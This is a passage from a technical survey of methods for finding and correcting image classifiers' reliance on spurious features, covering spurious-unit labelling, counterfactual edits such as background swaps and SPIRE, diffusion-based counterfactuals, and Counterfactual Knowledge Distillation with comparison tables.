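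In the robust ResNet-50, the correction raised the AUC for "bookshop" from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the correction, the network usually ranked photographs of ordinary shopfronts above those of bookshops. Test accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, partly because the network could no longer use the surrounding players to recognise pucks. In the larger networks, the correction usually changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, but it improved the AUC much less.

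Spurious ImageNet somewhat favours SpuFix, since both use the same components. The 30 independently collected photographs are therefore a better test, and on these SpuFix reduced the robust network's wrong predictions from 21 to 7.

SpuFix doesn't change negative contributions, so it may remove only part of the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. In the example with two snow units, it removes the 2 points a fox gains on snow, but not the 2 points it loses on grass. The classifier would no longer label an empty snowfield "fox" because of this component, but it could still miss a fox on grass.

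### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang and colleagues used the spurious units to sort images that already had class labels. The spuriosity of an image *x* for class *k* is the average standardised output of the class's spurious units:

$$s_k(x)=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{j\in S_k}\frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here S<sub>k</sub> is the set of spurious units, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a unit's output over the class. Images of otters in rippling water rank near the top for "otter", and images of otters on land rank near the bottom. The researchers call the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images of each class the "spurious gap".

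They measured it for 89 networks and the 357 classes with a spurious unit. Every network was less accurate on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points. The gap varied much more between classes than between networks, and classes with a large gap in one network tended to have a large gap in another (average correlation 0.69). These results support the idea that the training data largely determines which spurious features networks learn, and they partly justify applying the labels for one network's units to other networks.

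Like low worst-group accuracy, the gap does not prove reliance, because the two sets of photographs may differ in other ways. In some classes, these differences reverse the gap. Networks were 54 points less accurate on the "car wheel" images with the highest spuriosity than on those with the lowest, because the high-spuriosity images often showed a whole car, and cars have their own classes. About 16% of the classes had a reversed gap. In the five most extreme, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. A reversed gap is therefore a useful sign that the labels need checking.

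To reduce the gap, Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each of the 357 classes. This narrowed the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images from the same classes did not close the gap. This is a good comparison, but the team used the same ranking to choose the training images and to measure the improvement.

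The method is also practical for smaller collections. Wang and colleagues kept a robust network trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer for each task, which takes minutes. In Waterbirds, they found units that responded entirely to the background. In CelebA, whose best-known spurious feature is gender, they found that some units used to predict hair colour responded to the face, and the images that activated these units most and least differed by race. A wildlife project could use the same approach, although the robust network's units might not detect a pattern that matters only in camera-trap images.

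### Replacing the human labellers

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, tried to automate the labelling of features as core or spurious. Their program adjusts the text input to a text-to-image model until the generated pictures raise both a unit's output and the class score. A second program looks for the class object in ten of these pictures. If the object covers too small a share of the pixels on average, the unit counts as spurious.

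They compared the results with the Salient ImageNet labels for 90 classes, 15 for each number of spurious units from zero to five. Agreement was above 80% for animals and other animate classes in which the workers had given all five units the same label, and it was also high for the corresponding inanimate classes. It fell to about 50% for classes with both core and spurious units.

That is no better than guessing. Across all the mixed classes, exactly half the units are spurious by design, so a program that called every unit core would also agree with half the labels. Pennisi and colleagues blame errors in the human labels, and the inconsistent votes on "groom" suggest that there are some. But the program's objective may be another cause. Because it also raises the class score, the pictures may show whatever the network generally associates with the class, even when the unit responds to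 something else. Agreement would then be good when all five units have the same label and poor when they don't.

In a study, 100 students rated the generated pictures as more similar to the highlighted parts of real images than feature attacks were, with averages of 3.08 and 2.40 out of 5. This suggests that the pictures could help human labellers, even if the automatic decision is unreliable. Pennisi and colleagues also report that the results depend on the random starting point and are sometimes unclear.

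In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use existing images rather than generating new ones. For each unit, their program collects the images that produce the strongest responses, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops each to the part that caused the response. CLIP or a similar model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the program averages these lists. It can then compare the average with the list the same model produces for a phrase such as "snow". A user can search for all the snow units in a network, or have the program give each unit the closest label from a prepared set.

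To audit a classifier, the user supplies one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. The program labels units that match neither list as unexpected, so the user can check them for features nobody had thought of. It also computes each unit's relevance to individual predictions using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Dreyer and colleagues report that the method found units tied to spurious correlations and could compare a melanoma classifier with the criteria doctors use. People still decide what is spurious, but once per concept instead of once per unit.

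Averaging is the main risk, because if half of a unit's strongest images show snow and half show zebras, the average may match neither word well. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that units can respond to several concepts and provide a measure for detecting this. CLIP's own associations also introduce errors, which could affect the labels of many units at once.

### What each method misses

| Method | Who or what supplies the labels | Spurious features it is likely to miss |
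|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet and Spuriosity Rankings | Five paid workers per unit | Those in a small share of a class's images |
| Neural principal components | Two people | Those in nearly every image of a class, which cause little variation |
| DiffExplainer | An image generator and an object-finding program | Those in classes that also have core units |
| SemanticLens | CLIP and lists of concepts | Those that CLIP represents poorly, or that share a unit with something else |

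Combining the first two methods would probably help, since one ranks features by their average contribution and the other by their variation. In a wildlife classifier, a feature may well be present in nearly every image of a species. If all the training photographs of that species came from one camera, for example, the background would hardly vary.

All of these methods have more trouble with features that people can't see in a handful of pictures. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not detect features without a definite location, such as a person's gender. Traces of file compression are also a problem, because the units of a robust network may not respond to anything so faint, even when an ordinary network relies on it. Wang and colleagues argue that patterns with no meaning to people should be left out anyway. That is reasonable for the artificial distortions they have in mind,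 but less so for compression settings, which can correlate with the class in real image collections.

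## Counterfactual images made by removing or replacing one part

Labels for salient regions and internal features can suggest that a fox classifier responds to snow. To test this, researchers can replace the snow in a photograph with grass, without changing the fox, and run the edited picture through the classifier. If nothing else changed, any difference in the output comes from the snow.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, give an example in which the results of editing an image contradicted its saliency map. The map for a picture of a person with a tennis racket suggested that the classifier recognised the racket without using the person. But when the researchers removed the person, the classifier no longer detected a racket, and when they removed only the racket, it still detected one.

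### Flip rate and mean change in score

The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit. The mean change in score is the average drop in the score of the original class. For *n* images x<sub>i</sub> with edited versions x′<sub>i</sub>,

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x'_i)\neq\hat y(x_i)\big],\qquad \text{mean change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-f(x'_i)\big)$$

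where ŷ is the predicted class, *f* is the score of the class predicted for the original image, and **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that replacing snow with grass lowers a classifier's "fox" score by 3 points in each of 100 photographs and leaves the other scores unchanged. If "fox" led the next class by more than 3 points in 80 of them and by less than 3 in the other 20, the flip rate is 20%. In a set of blurred photographs where "fox" always led by less than 3 points, the same classifier would have a flip rate of 100%, but the mean change in score would still be 3 points.

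The flip rate is easier to interpret because it counts the records whose predicted class would change, but it misses reliance that is too weak to change the class. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) therefore measures the drop in score. Rises and drops can cancel out in an average, so *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) averages the absolute change in one class's lead over the other.

### What to put in the hole

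A program that removes snow from an image has to put something in its place. A grey box may itself affect the classifier's output, as it can in occlusion maps. The program could blur the snow instead, but Hinns and Martens (2024) point out in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* that blurring may have little effect on snow or still water, while it can change fur significantly. Blurring is therefore a weaker test of whether a classifier relies on snow than of whether it relies on fur.

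Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill the hole with a generative model, which completes the picture from its surroundings. Ideally, the test would average the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly be in region *r*, given the rest of the image:

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{\hat x_r}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},\hat x_r)\big]$$

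Here *c* is the class, x<sub>∖r</sub> is the part of the image that stays, and x̂<sub>r</sub> is a fill drawn from the generative model.

Chang and colleagues compared ways of filling in missing pixels by removing random pixels from 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which should not hide the object. The classifier consistently gave the correct class a higher probability with fills from two generative networks than with grey, blur or random colours, so the simpler fills themselves made the object harder for the classifier to recognise.

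They also used in-filling to search for the region that matters most. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 2<sup>50,176</sup> possible regions, too many to test one by one, so their program gives each cell of a 56-by-56 grid a probability of being replaced. It draws random regions from these probabilities, fills them, runs the resulting images through the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities. After 300 rounds, which take about a minute, the probabilities form a saliency map.

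The search can have either of two goals. Let *s* be the logarithm of the odds the classifier gives to the class, and let λ be a cost per pixel. One goal is to find a small region *r* whose replacement lowers the score most, and the other is to find a small region *k* that keeps the score high when the program replaces everything else:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(\text{replace } r)\big]+\lambda|r|,\qquad \max_k\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(\text{keep only } k)\big]-\lambda|k|$$

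Chang and colleagues found that searching for a region to delete produced more artefacts than searching for a region to keep. They suspect that the deletion goal is too easy, because raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes achieves it. In most experiments, they therefore searched for a region to keep.

Maps made with the stronger generative network had less of their highlighted area outside the box around the object than maps made with any other fill. This is doubtful evidence of quality, since the classifier may use the background. In a picture of a tench, for example, the map highlighted the net around the fish. More convincingly, when the researchers replaced pixels in order of importance, they needed fewer pixels to lower the score by a given amount if the map was made with a generative fill. The test used one of the same generative networks, which may have favoured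 maps made with it, but maps made with other context-based fills also beat those made with blur or noise.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generative model limits how well their method can work. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fills constrain the results too much, and proposes filling with knockoffs instead, which are artificial values that imitate the statistical relations among the original values.

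### Swapping backgrounds

Cutting out the object and pasting it onto another photograph requires no image generation. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". The table shows the accuracy of the best of five networks trained on all of ImageNet and the best of five trained on only the nine classes.

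| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Background only | 20.6% | 45.7% |

Moving objects to random backgrounds lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 19.2 points. Moving them to new backgrounds from the right class lowered it by 11.4 points, which may reflect rough edges from the cutting, traces of the old background, or differences between two backgrounds of the same class. Only the remaining 7.8 points measure the effect of a background from the wrong class. This difference was between 6 and 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 points for the others.

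Two of the best-known figures from these experiments need careful interpretation. Xiao and colleagues report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They counted pictures that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background, so the figure includes mistakes caused by cutting and pasting. They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network output the background's class. This is a worst case, found by trying many backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

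Networks trained on images with randomly swapped backgrounds varied in accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points across the five test sets that included the object. The objects therefore contained enough information for fairly stable classification, and networks with ordinary training had not fully used it.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) extends these experiments to backgrounds at different semantic distances from the object, and concludes that recognition declines steadily with distance. It also tests objects on plain black, plain white and random noise. These controls help show how well a network recognises the object without scenery, although each of these backgrounds is itself unusual.

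### SPIRE: removing one object to test another

A background swap can't show which part of the background matters. SPIRE, a method by Plumb and colleagues, tests one object at a time. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

To test whether a classifier uses people to detect tennis rackets, SPIRE selects photographs that contain both. It covers the box around each person with grey, leaving the racket visible, and counts how often the racket prediction changes. The prediction changed 63% of the time. Results on unedited photographs supported this finding, as the classifier detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. SPIRE repeats the test for other pairs of objects and ranks the pairs by how often the prediction changes, and a user decides which of the highest-ranked pairs are spurious.

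The researchers also planted correlations between 13 pairs of objects by choosing which photographs to train on. For five pairs, even a very strong positive correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on a balanced test set, so those classifiers apparently did not rely on the second object. For the other eight, accuracy fell as the correlation grew stronger in either direction. The flip rate generally changed more with the correlation in these eight pairs than in the other five, so it could mostly be used to distinguish the two groups. However, this comparison is based on the shape of the curves and doesn't give a false alarm rate.

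In the full COCO collection, about 2,700 pairs of objects appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. For 29 of these pairs, removing the second object changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. They included forks and dining tables, dogs and sheep, and toothbrushes and people. People are no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in others, so counting how often the two appear together would have missed that pair. For ties and cats, the correlation was negative, and the presence of a cat made the classifier less likely to predict a tie. The flip rate can find such cases because it counts changes in both directions.

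The grey boxes could have caused some of these flips. Across all the pairs, covering an object changed the prediction only 10% of the time on average, so Plumb and colleagues think the boxes are unlikely to explain rates above 40%. This average is a useful baseline, but it doesn't account for the size of the box, and a person usually fills much more of a picture than a fork does. A grey box of the same size elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer comparison.

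When a classifier was trained to tell runways from streets, removing aeroplanes from pictures of runways changed its prediction 50.7% of the time. Plumb and colleagues retrained the classifier on edited pictures in which aeroplanes were no longer associated with runways. On unedited photographs, weighted so that aeroplanes were equally common in both classes, average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2. On the original mix, it fell only from 95.0 to 92.8. The classifier could evidently recognise most runways without an aeroplane once aeroplanes were no longer a useful cue in training.

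### Counterfactual Frequency tables

SPIRE requires images with outlined objects, which most collections lack. Hinns and Martens instead use a segmentation model to divide each picture into named regions, such as "river" and "tree". A second program edits one region at a time by blurring it, changing its colour or filling it with something else, and runs each edited picture through the classifier. Whenever the predicted class changes, the method records the region's name. A Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) table lists how often each name was recorded.

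In a simple test on handwritten digits, each digit had its own background colour, and changing the colour changed the prediction every time. A harder test used a standard ResNet-50 and ImageNet images of rowing boats. The researchers told an image generator to replace the water with grass, which changed the prediction for 68.8% of the regions named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea".

This is better evidence that the classifier relies on water than the presence of water in boat pictures is, but it probably overstates that reliance. Grass is evidence for other classes, so a flip can come from the added grass as well as the lost water. In at least one picture, the generator also changed the passengers' faces and wrote text over the grass. Replacing the water with different water would have shown how many flips came from the editing itself.

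The researchers also put watermarks on 10% of the horse pictures in a collection of horses and zebras. Because most pictures had no watermark, removing watermarks changed the prediction in only 1.2% of all pictures, which put watermarks seventh on the list, behind trees and grass. But removal changed the prediction for 24.5% of the watermarks that the program found, the highest rate of any region. CoF tables should report the flip rate for each name as well as the number of flips, or common objects will hide rare shortcuts.

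The watermark's lead was small, however. "Banner" had a rate of 23.8% and "rock" 21.7%, and the list included names found in as few as 20 pictures. The researchers also filled in the watermarks but blurred everything else. Someone who didn't know about the watermark could not have picked it out with confidence.

CoF tables resemble the tables that SECA makes from people's descriptions of salient regions, but they are better evidence that a classifier relies on a feature. Snow can rank highly in SECA even if the classifier uses only the coat. In that case, a clean edit of the snow would not change the prediction, so snow would not appear in the CoF table. CoF tables also don't require paid annotators.

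However, SECA's annotators can type any word. The main segmentation model that Hinns and Martens used can assign only 133 names, and "watermark" is not one of them. They found the watermarks by using a second model to search for them by name, so the test could only confirm what they already suspected. Such a table is also unlikely to reveal a colour cast or compression traces, since neither belongs to a named region.

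### When removing one cue changes nothing

A flip rate of zero does not prove that a classifier ignores a feature. Suppose that foxes usually appear with both snow and bare trees, while badgers appear with grass and hedges. The table shows the "fox" score minus the "badger" score for two classifiers. In both, the fox's coat adds 3 points to this difference. In the first, snow and bare trees each add 2 points, while grass and hedges each subtract 2. In the second, the background adds 4 points if it contains snow, bare trees or both, and subtracts 4 if it contains neither.

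| Edit to a photograph of a fox | Cues add up | Either cue is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Snow replaced with grass | 3 | 7 |
| Bare trees replaced with a hedge | 3 | 7 |
| Both replaced | −1 | −1 |

Neither classifier changes its answer after a single edit, but both label the fox a badger after two. In the first classifier, the change in score after one edit reveals the problem. Alavi shows that this can happen in a simple linear model, and observed it in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted cues. A search that stopped when no single edit changed a prediction could end before finding enough of the cues.

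For the second classifier, even the score stays the same until both cues are gone. Testing every pair of regions would reveal this, but a picture with 20 regions has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Adding a cue takes fewer tests. Putting snow into a photograph of a fox beside a hedge on grass raises the lead from −1 to 7. Chang and colleagues' search for a small region to keep could also find the snow, because the snow is enough without the trees.

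### Edits that remove too little or too much

In-filling can restore the feature it was meant to remove. A generative model will probably fill a hole surrounded by snow with more snow, and the classifier's unchanged score would then look like evidence that it doesn't rely on snow. For their background-only pictures, Xiao and colleagues covered the object with a repeated strip of background instead of in-filling, because a model might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Even a blank hole can reveal information about the object. A network trained on objects against black was about 23% accurate on background-only pictures with a blank hole, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because the size of the hole was a clue to the object.

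An edit can also damage the core feature. Removing the snow around a fox may remove its white tail tip or its feet, and a flip would then say nothing about snow. Checking a sample of the edits by eye limits how wrong the result can be. If *g* is the measured flip rate and δ is the share of faulty edits, the flip rate among the sound edits must satisfy

$$\frac{g-\delta}{1-\delta}\;\le\;g_{\text{sound}}\;\le\;\frac{g}{1-\delta}$$

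Alavi uses the upper limit to guarantee a classifier's accuracy on edited images. If a fifth of the edits in the racket test had been faulty, the true rate would lie between 54% and 79%, which would still be strong evidence that the classifier relies on people. With the same share of faulty edits and a measured rate of 10%, the true rate would lie between 0% and 12.5%.

Programs can reject some faulty edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that aligns the edited picture with the original and measures whether the changes fall mainly inside the target's outline. But Alavi warns that a filter can bias the result if it rejects sound edits more often when they change the prediction. Wang and Lu keep only edits that lower the score by at least a set amount. This suits their purpose of tracing a cue through the network's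 layers, but an average over those edits would exaggerate how much the classifier relies on the cue.

### Control edits

Control edits measure how much the editing itself changes the output. To test whether a classifier relies on snow, researchers could also remove an equal area of something that should not affect the prediction, using the same fill. If removing snow changes 40% of predictions and the control edit changes 35%, there is little evidence that the classifier relies on snow. Choosing the control area is hard because a patch near the fox may affect the prediction more than a patch in the corner.

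A closer control replaces the snow with different snow, which disturbs the same pixels but keeps the feature. Alavi recommends such placebo edits, particularly when researchers have selected pictures on which the classifier was unusually confident or unsure, because any large edit tends to change those scores.

Editors that redraw the whole picture need another control, in which they are told to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports this control for a model that answers questions about pictures. In 500 examples, redrawing alone changed the answer 3.6% of the time and shifted the answer probabilities by an average of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing an object shifted them by a further 0.061. The editor's artefacts could therefore explain only about a third of the total shift.

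Researchers can repeat the test with a different generator to check whether the results depend on quirks of the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did so with an older in-filling network and reports that its main findings held. To avoid problems with segmentation, researchers can recolour or recompress the whole picture, or search a plain grid as Chang and colleagues did, so that the test does not depend on a list of names of things to segment.

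### Editing by written instruction

Recent image editors follow instructions such as "replace the snow with grass", which lets a program test ideas that nobody listed in advance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, in which a language model runs the whole investigation. The model proposes a feature, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the idea based on the classifier's scores. It then generates new pictures with and without the feature. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the model starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

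Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models that had each been deliberately made to rely on a particular attribute, and found that it did better with this final check than without it. SAIA also reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These are plausible leads, but the final check compares separately generated pictures, which can differ in more than the feature being tested. The 130 test models are also easier cases than real ones, because each relies on an attribute that has a name.

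Alavi's program compares captions of pictures that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence with captions of pictures it classifies confidently, then edits pictures to test the differences. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a collection with two planted cues, retraining with exact edits from the tools that built the collections beat methods that use group labels. Retraining with generated edits improved on ordinary training in five of six collections, but did worse than retraining with exact edits. Exact edits would not be available for a new collection of camera-trap photographs.

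## Counterfactual images generated to change the prediction

A search for a counterfactual image starts from the prediction, so no person or program has to suspect a particular feature first, as they must when replacing snow with grass. A program alters a photograph of a fox in snow as little as possible until the classifier outputs "badger", and a person then looks at what changed. If the new picture shows the same fox on grass, the classifier probably relies on the background.

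### Three conditions

Let *x* be the original photograph and *t* the class the search is aiming for. The program looks for an image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y(x')=t,\qquad x'\in\mathcal{M}$$

where *d* measures how far apart two images are, ŷ is the predicted class, and 𝓜 is the set of images that could be real photographs. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) uses a related version with a fixed budget ε. It looks for the image within that distance of the original to which the classifier gives the highest probability of class *t*:

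$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;p_t(x')$$

The second version leaves out 𝓜, which is hard to write down. For an ordinary classifier, the result is usually an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original to a person but contains faint noise that changes the prediction.

A search for the nearest image that changes the class can return invisible noise, even if the classifier also relies heavily on a spurious feature such as snow. Suppose a linear classifier's lead for "fox" over "badger" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction lowers the lead would reduce it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9 points. Nobody would see the difference, and the distance from the original, measured as the square root of the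 sum of squared changes, would be only 1.5. Darkening a snowfield that fills a third of the picture by 0.5 would give a distance of 112.

Deep networks respond to tiny changes in an image much as linear models do, although they are not linear. Delzer and Bender point out that an image altered in this way provides no information about the concepts a classifier relies on. The noise affects the output, but nobody can name what it contains or look for it in other photographs.

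One solution is to train the classifier to withstand small distortions. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* argues that this is necessary if the search changes pixels directly. But such training doesn't help with examining an ordinary classifier already in use. For those classifiers, researchers add a generative model, which keeps the search close to images that look like photographs.

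### A diffusion method step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts with random noise and removes a little at a time. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, steer this process with the classifier they want to examine:

1. The program adds noise to the original photograph.
2. The diffusion model estimates what the noisy picture x<sub>τ</sub> would look like without noise. The classifier needs this estimate because it learned from clean photographs.
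3. The program computes two gradients. The first, g<sub>c</sub>, points towards a higher probability of the target class, and the second, g<sub>d</sub>, points away from the original photograph.
4. It combines them and shifts the diffusion model's next step accordingly:

$$g=0.1\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}-0.15\,\frac{g_d}{\|g_d\|},\qquad \mu=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\|\mu_\theta\|\,g$$

5. It draws a slightly less noisy picture from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ<sub>θ</sub>, then returns to step 2 until no noise is left.

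Here μ<sub>θ</sub> and Σ<sub>θ</sub> are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model would use without steering. Dividing each gradient by its length fixes the balance between changing the class and staying close to the original image. Augustin and colleagues report that the same two constants work across images and classifiers.

The gradient of an ordinary classifier still works poorly, because much of it points towards noise. The method therefore uses a second, robust classifier, trained to withstand small distortions, whose gradient points towards visible changes. The program chooses the direction closest to the robust classifier's gradient among those within 30° of the tested classifier's gradient. The result of this cone projection is g<sub>c</sub>. A small step in this direction raises the tested classifier's log-probability at least 87% (the cosine of 30°) as much as a step of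 the same size along its own gradient.

However, much of what people see may come from the second classifier, the robust one. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. If the two gradients are at right angles, the chosen direction is 0.87 times the tested classifier's gradient plus 0.5 times the robust classifier's, each scaled to length 1. The tested classifier's gradient may add mostly invisible noise.

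Neuhaus and colleagues adapted the method to add only a spurious feature. The usual search can raise the "hummingbird" probability by adding either a bird or a feeder. To add only the feeder, the search must increase α<sub>l</sub>, the contribution of the component that people labelled "feeder", rather than the probability of the whole class. If the classifier then outputs "hummingbird", the feeder was enough to produce that prediction. This tests a feature that somebody has already labelled, so it complements the open-ended search.

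### Reading the result

Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual "true" if the core feature changed and "false" if only a spurious feature did. In their portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, a true counterfactual gives an unsmiling person a smile, while a false one leaves the mouth unchanged and makes the watermark bolder. The false one is more useful because it suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

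Counterfactual images can show things that saliency maps can't, such as whether a classifier relies on an object's size. In one medical task, a classifier had to tell whether ovarian follicles, the small structures in which egg cells develop, were at an early or a growing stage. The core feature is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A saliency map could highlight the follicle whichever feature the classifier used. A counterfactual that changes the prediction by shrinking the follicle while keeping its cell layers suggests that the classifier used size.

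A true counterfactual is weaker evidence that a classifier is sound. Suppose snow adds 2 points to the fox's lead over the badger and grass subtracts 2. A fox's coat adds 3 points in a clear photograph but only 1 in a blurred one, and a badger's coat subtracts the same amounts.

| Photograph of a fox on snow | Original lead | Coat changed to a badger's | Snow changed to grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | −1 | 1 |
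| Blurred | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Replacing the snow lowers the lead by 4 points in both photographs, so the classifier relies on snow equally in each. But in the clear photograph only a change of coat produces "badger", so the counterfactual would not reveal the reliance on snow. It is therefore important to generate counterfactuals for many photographs, preferably several for each.

The counterfactuals also have to be sorted by whether they mainly change the core feature or a spurious one. A program can do this if people have outlined the core feature. It compares the total change inside the outline with the total change outside, and labels the counterfactual true if the change inside is larger. This fails if the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels, as cell structure and a colour cast do.

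### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) combined generated images with other evidence of shortcuts. Their classifiers did very well on new X-rays from the sources used in training and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also trained generative networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the networks changed these markers too.

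Together, these results are more convincing than any one alone. The external tests showed a problem without identifying it. The generative networks learned from the two groups of X-rays, not from the classifiers, so an altered marker shows only that markers differed between the groups. The saliency maps connected the markers to the classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results at a new hospital don't prove that a classifier uses signs of disease, because a shortcut may work there too.

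### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual images that reveal what a classifier wrongly relies on should also help to correct it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) presents a method for this called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). A program generates counterfactuals for the training images, and a teacher (a person or another program) decides whether each is true or false. CFKD adds the false ones to the training set with their original labels, so a fox that the program moved onto grass is still labelled "fox". The classifier then trains on the enlarged set.

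CFKD generates its images with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which makes a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients and uses that copy and a diffusion model to alter the photograph. SCE tries to change one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals of one photograph, it blocks the changes it has already made, so later ones have to alter the prediction in a different way.

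The researchers tested CFKD on five tasks. The follicle task had a natural correlation with size. In the other four, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of 1,000 images:

- squares, to be classified as bright or dark, with background brightness as the spurious feature
- smiling and unsmiling portraits, with the boldness of a watermark
- blond and other hair, with the person's gender
- tissue with and without tumours, with the colour cast of a particular hospital's images

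They measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and spurious feature. CFKD raised it from 51.1% to 94.5% for squares and from 65.9% to 83.9% for follicles. It did better than five other methods on every task except tumours, where one of them reached 81.3% and CFKD 78.7%. Four of the five were given perfect labels for the spurious feature, which CFKD did not receive.

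Two controls suggest that the improvement did not come merely from adding generated pictures. Random variations made with the same diffusion model raised accuracy only to 54.9% for squares and did not raise it for hair colour, tumours or follicles. In a version of the squares task with a weaker correlation, human, mask-based and classifier-based teachers all improved the classifier, while a teacher that judged at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

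The quality of the counterfactuals mattered a great deal. The table shows average group accuracy after repair with SCE and with three older programs. (ACE here is unrelated to the concept-extraction method compared with SECA.)

| Task | No repair | SCE | ACE | FastDiME | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
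| Tumours | 55.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 50.8% | 48.4% |

ACE was almost as good as SCE for the watermark but useless for the background of the squares. Bender and colleagues say that the older programs tend to favour features that cover few pixels, fail to reach a solution or produce too little variety. Someone who used ACE to look for spurious features could therefore find a watermark but miss a background, even though the background would matter more in a wildlife classifier.

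CFKD also worked when the spurious feature matched the class in every training image. This is an advantage over methods such as Bias-to-Text, which need examples of the classifier's errors.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods on nine datasets: the follicles and two versions of each of the other four tasks. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, it was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the other. They allowed only 800 training and 200 validation images for these tasks, so each rare group had eight training and two validation images.

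The table compares CFKD with two of the other methods, last-layer retraining (described earlier) and RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC finds a direction among the internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature, then penalises the classifier for responding to it. Both methods received correct labels for the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
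| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 58.2% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumours, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumours, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
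| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

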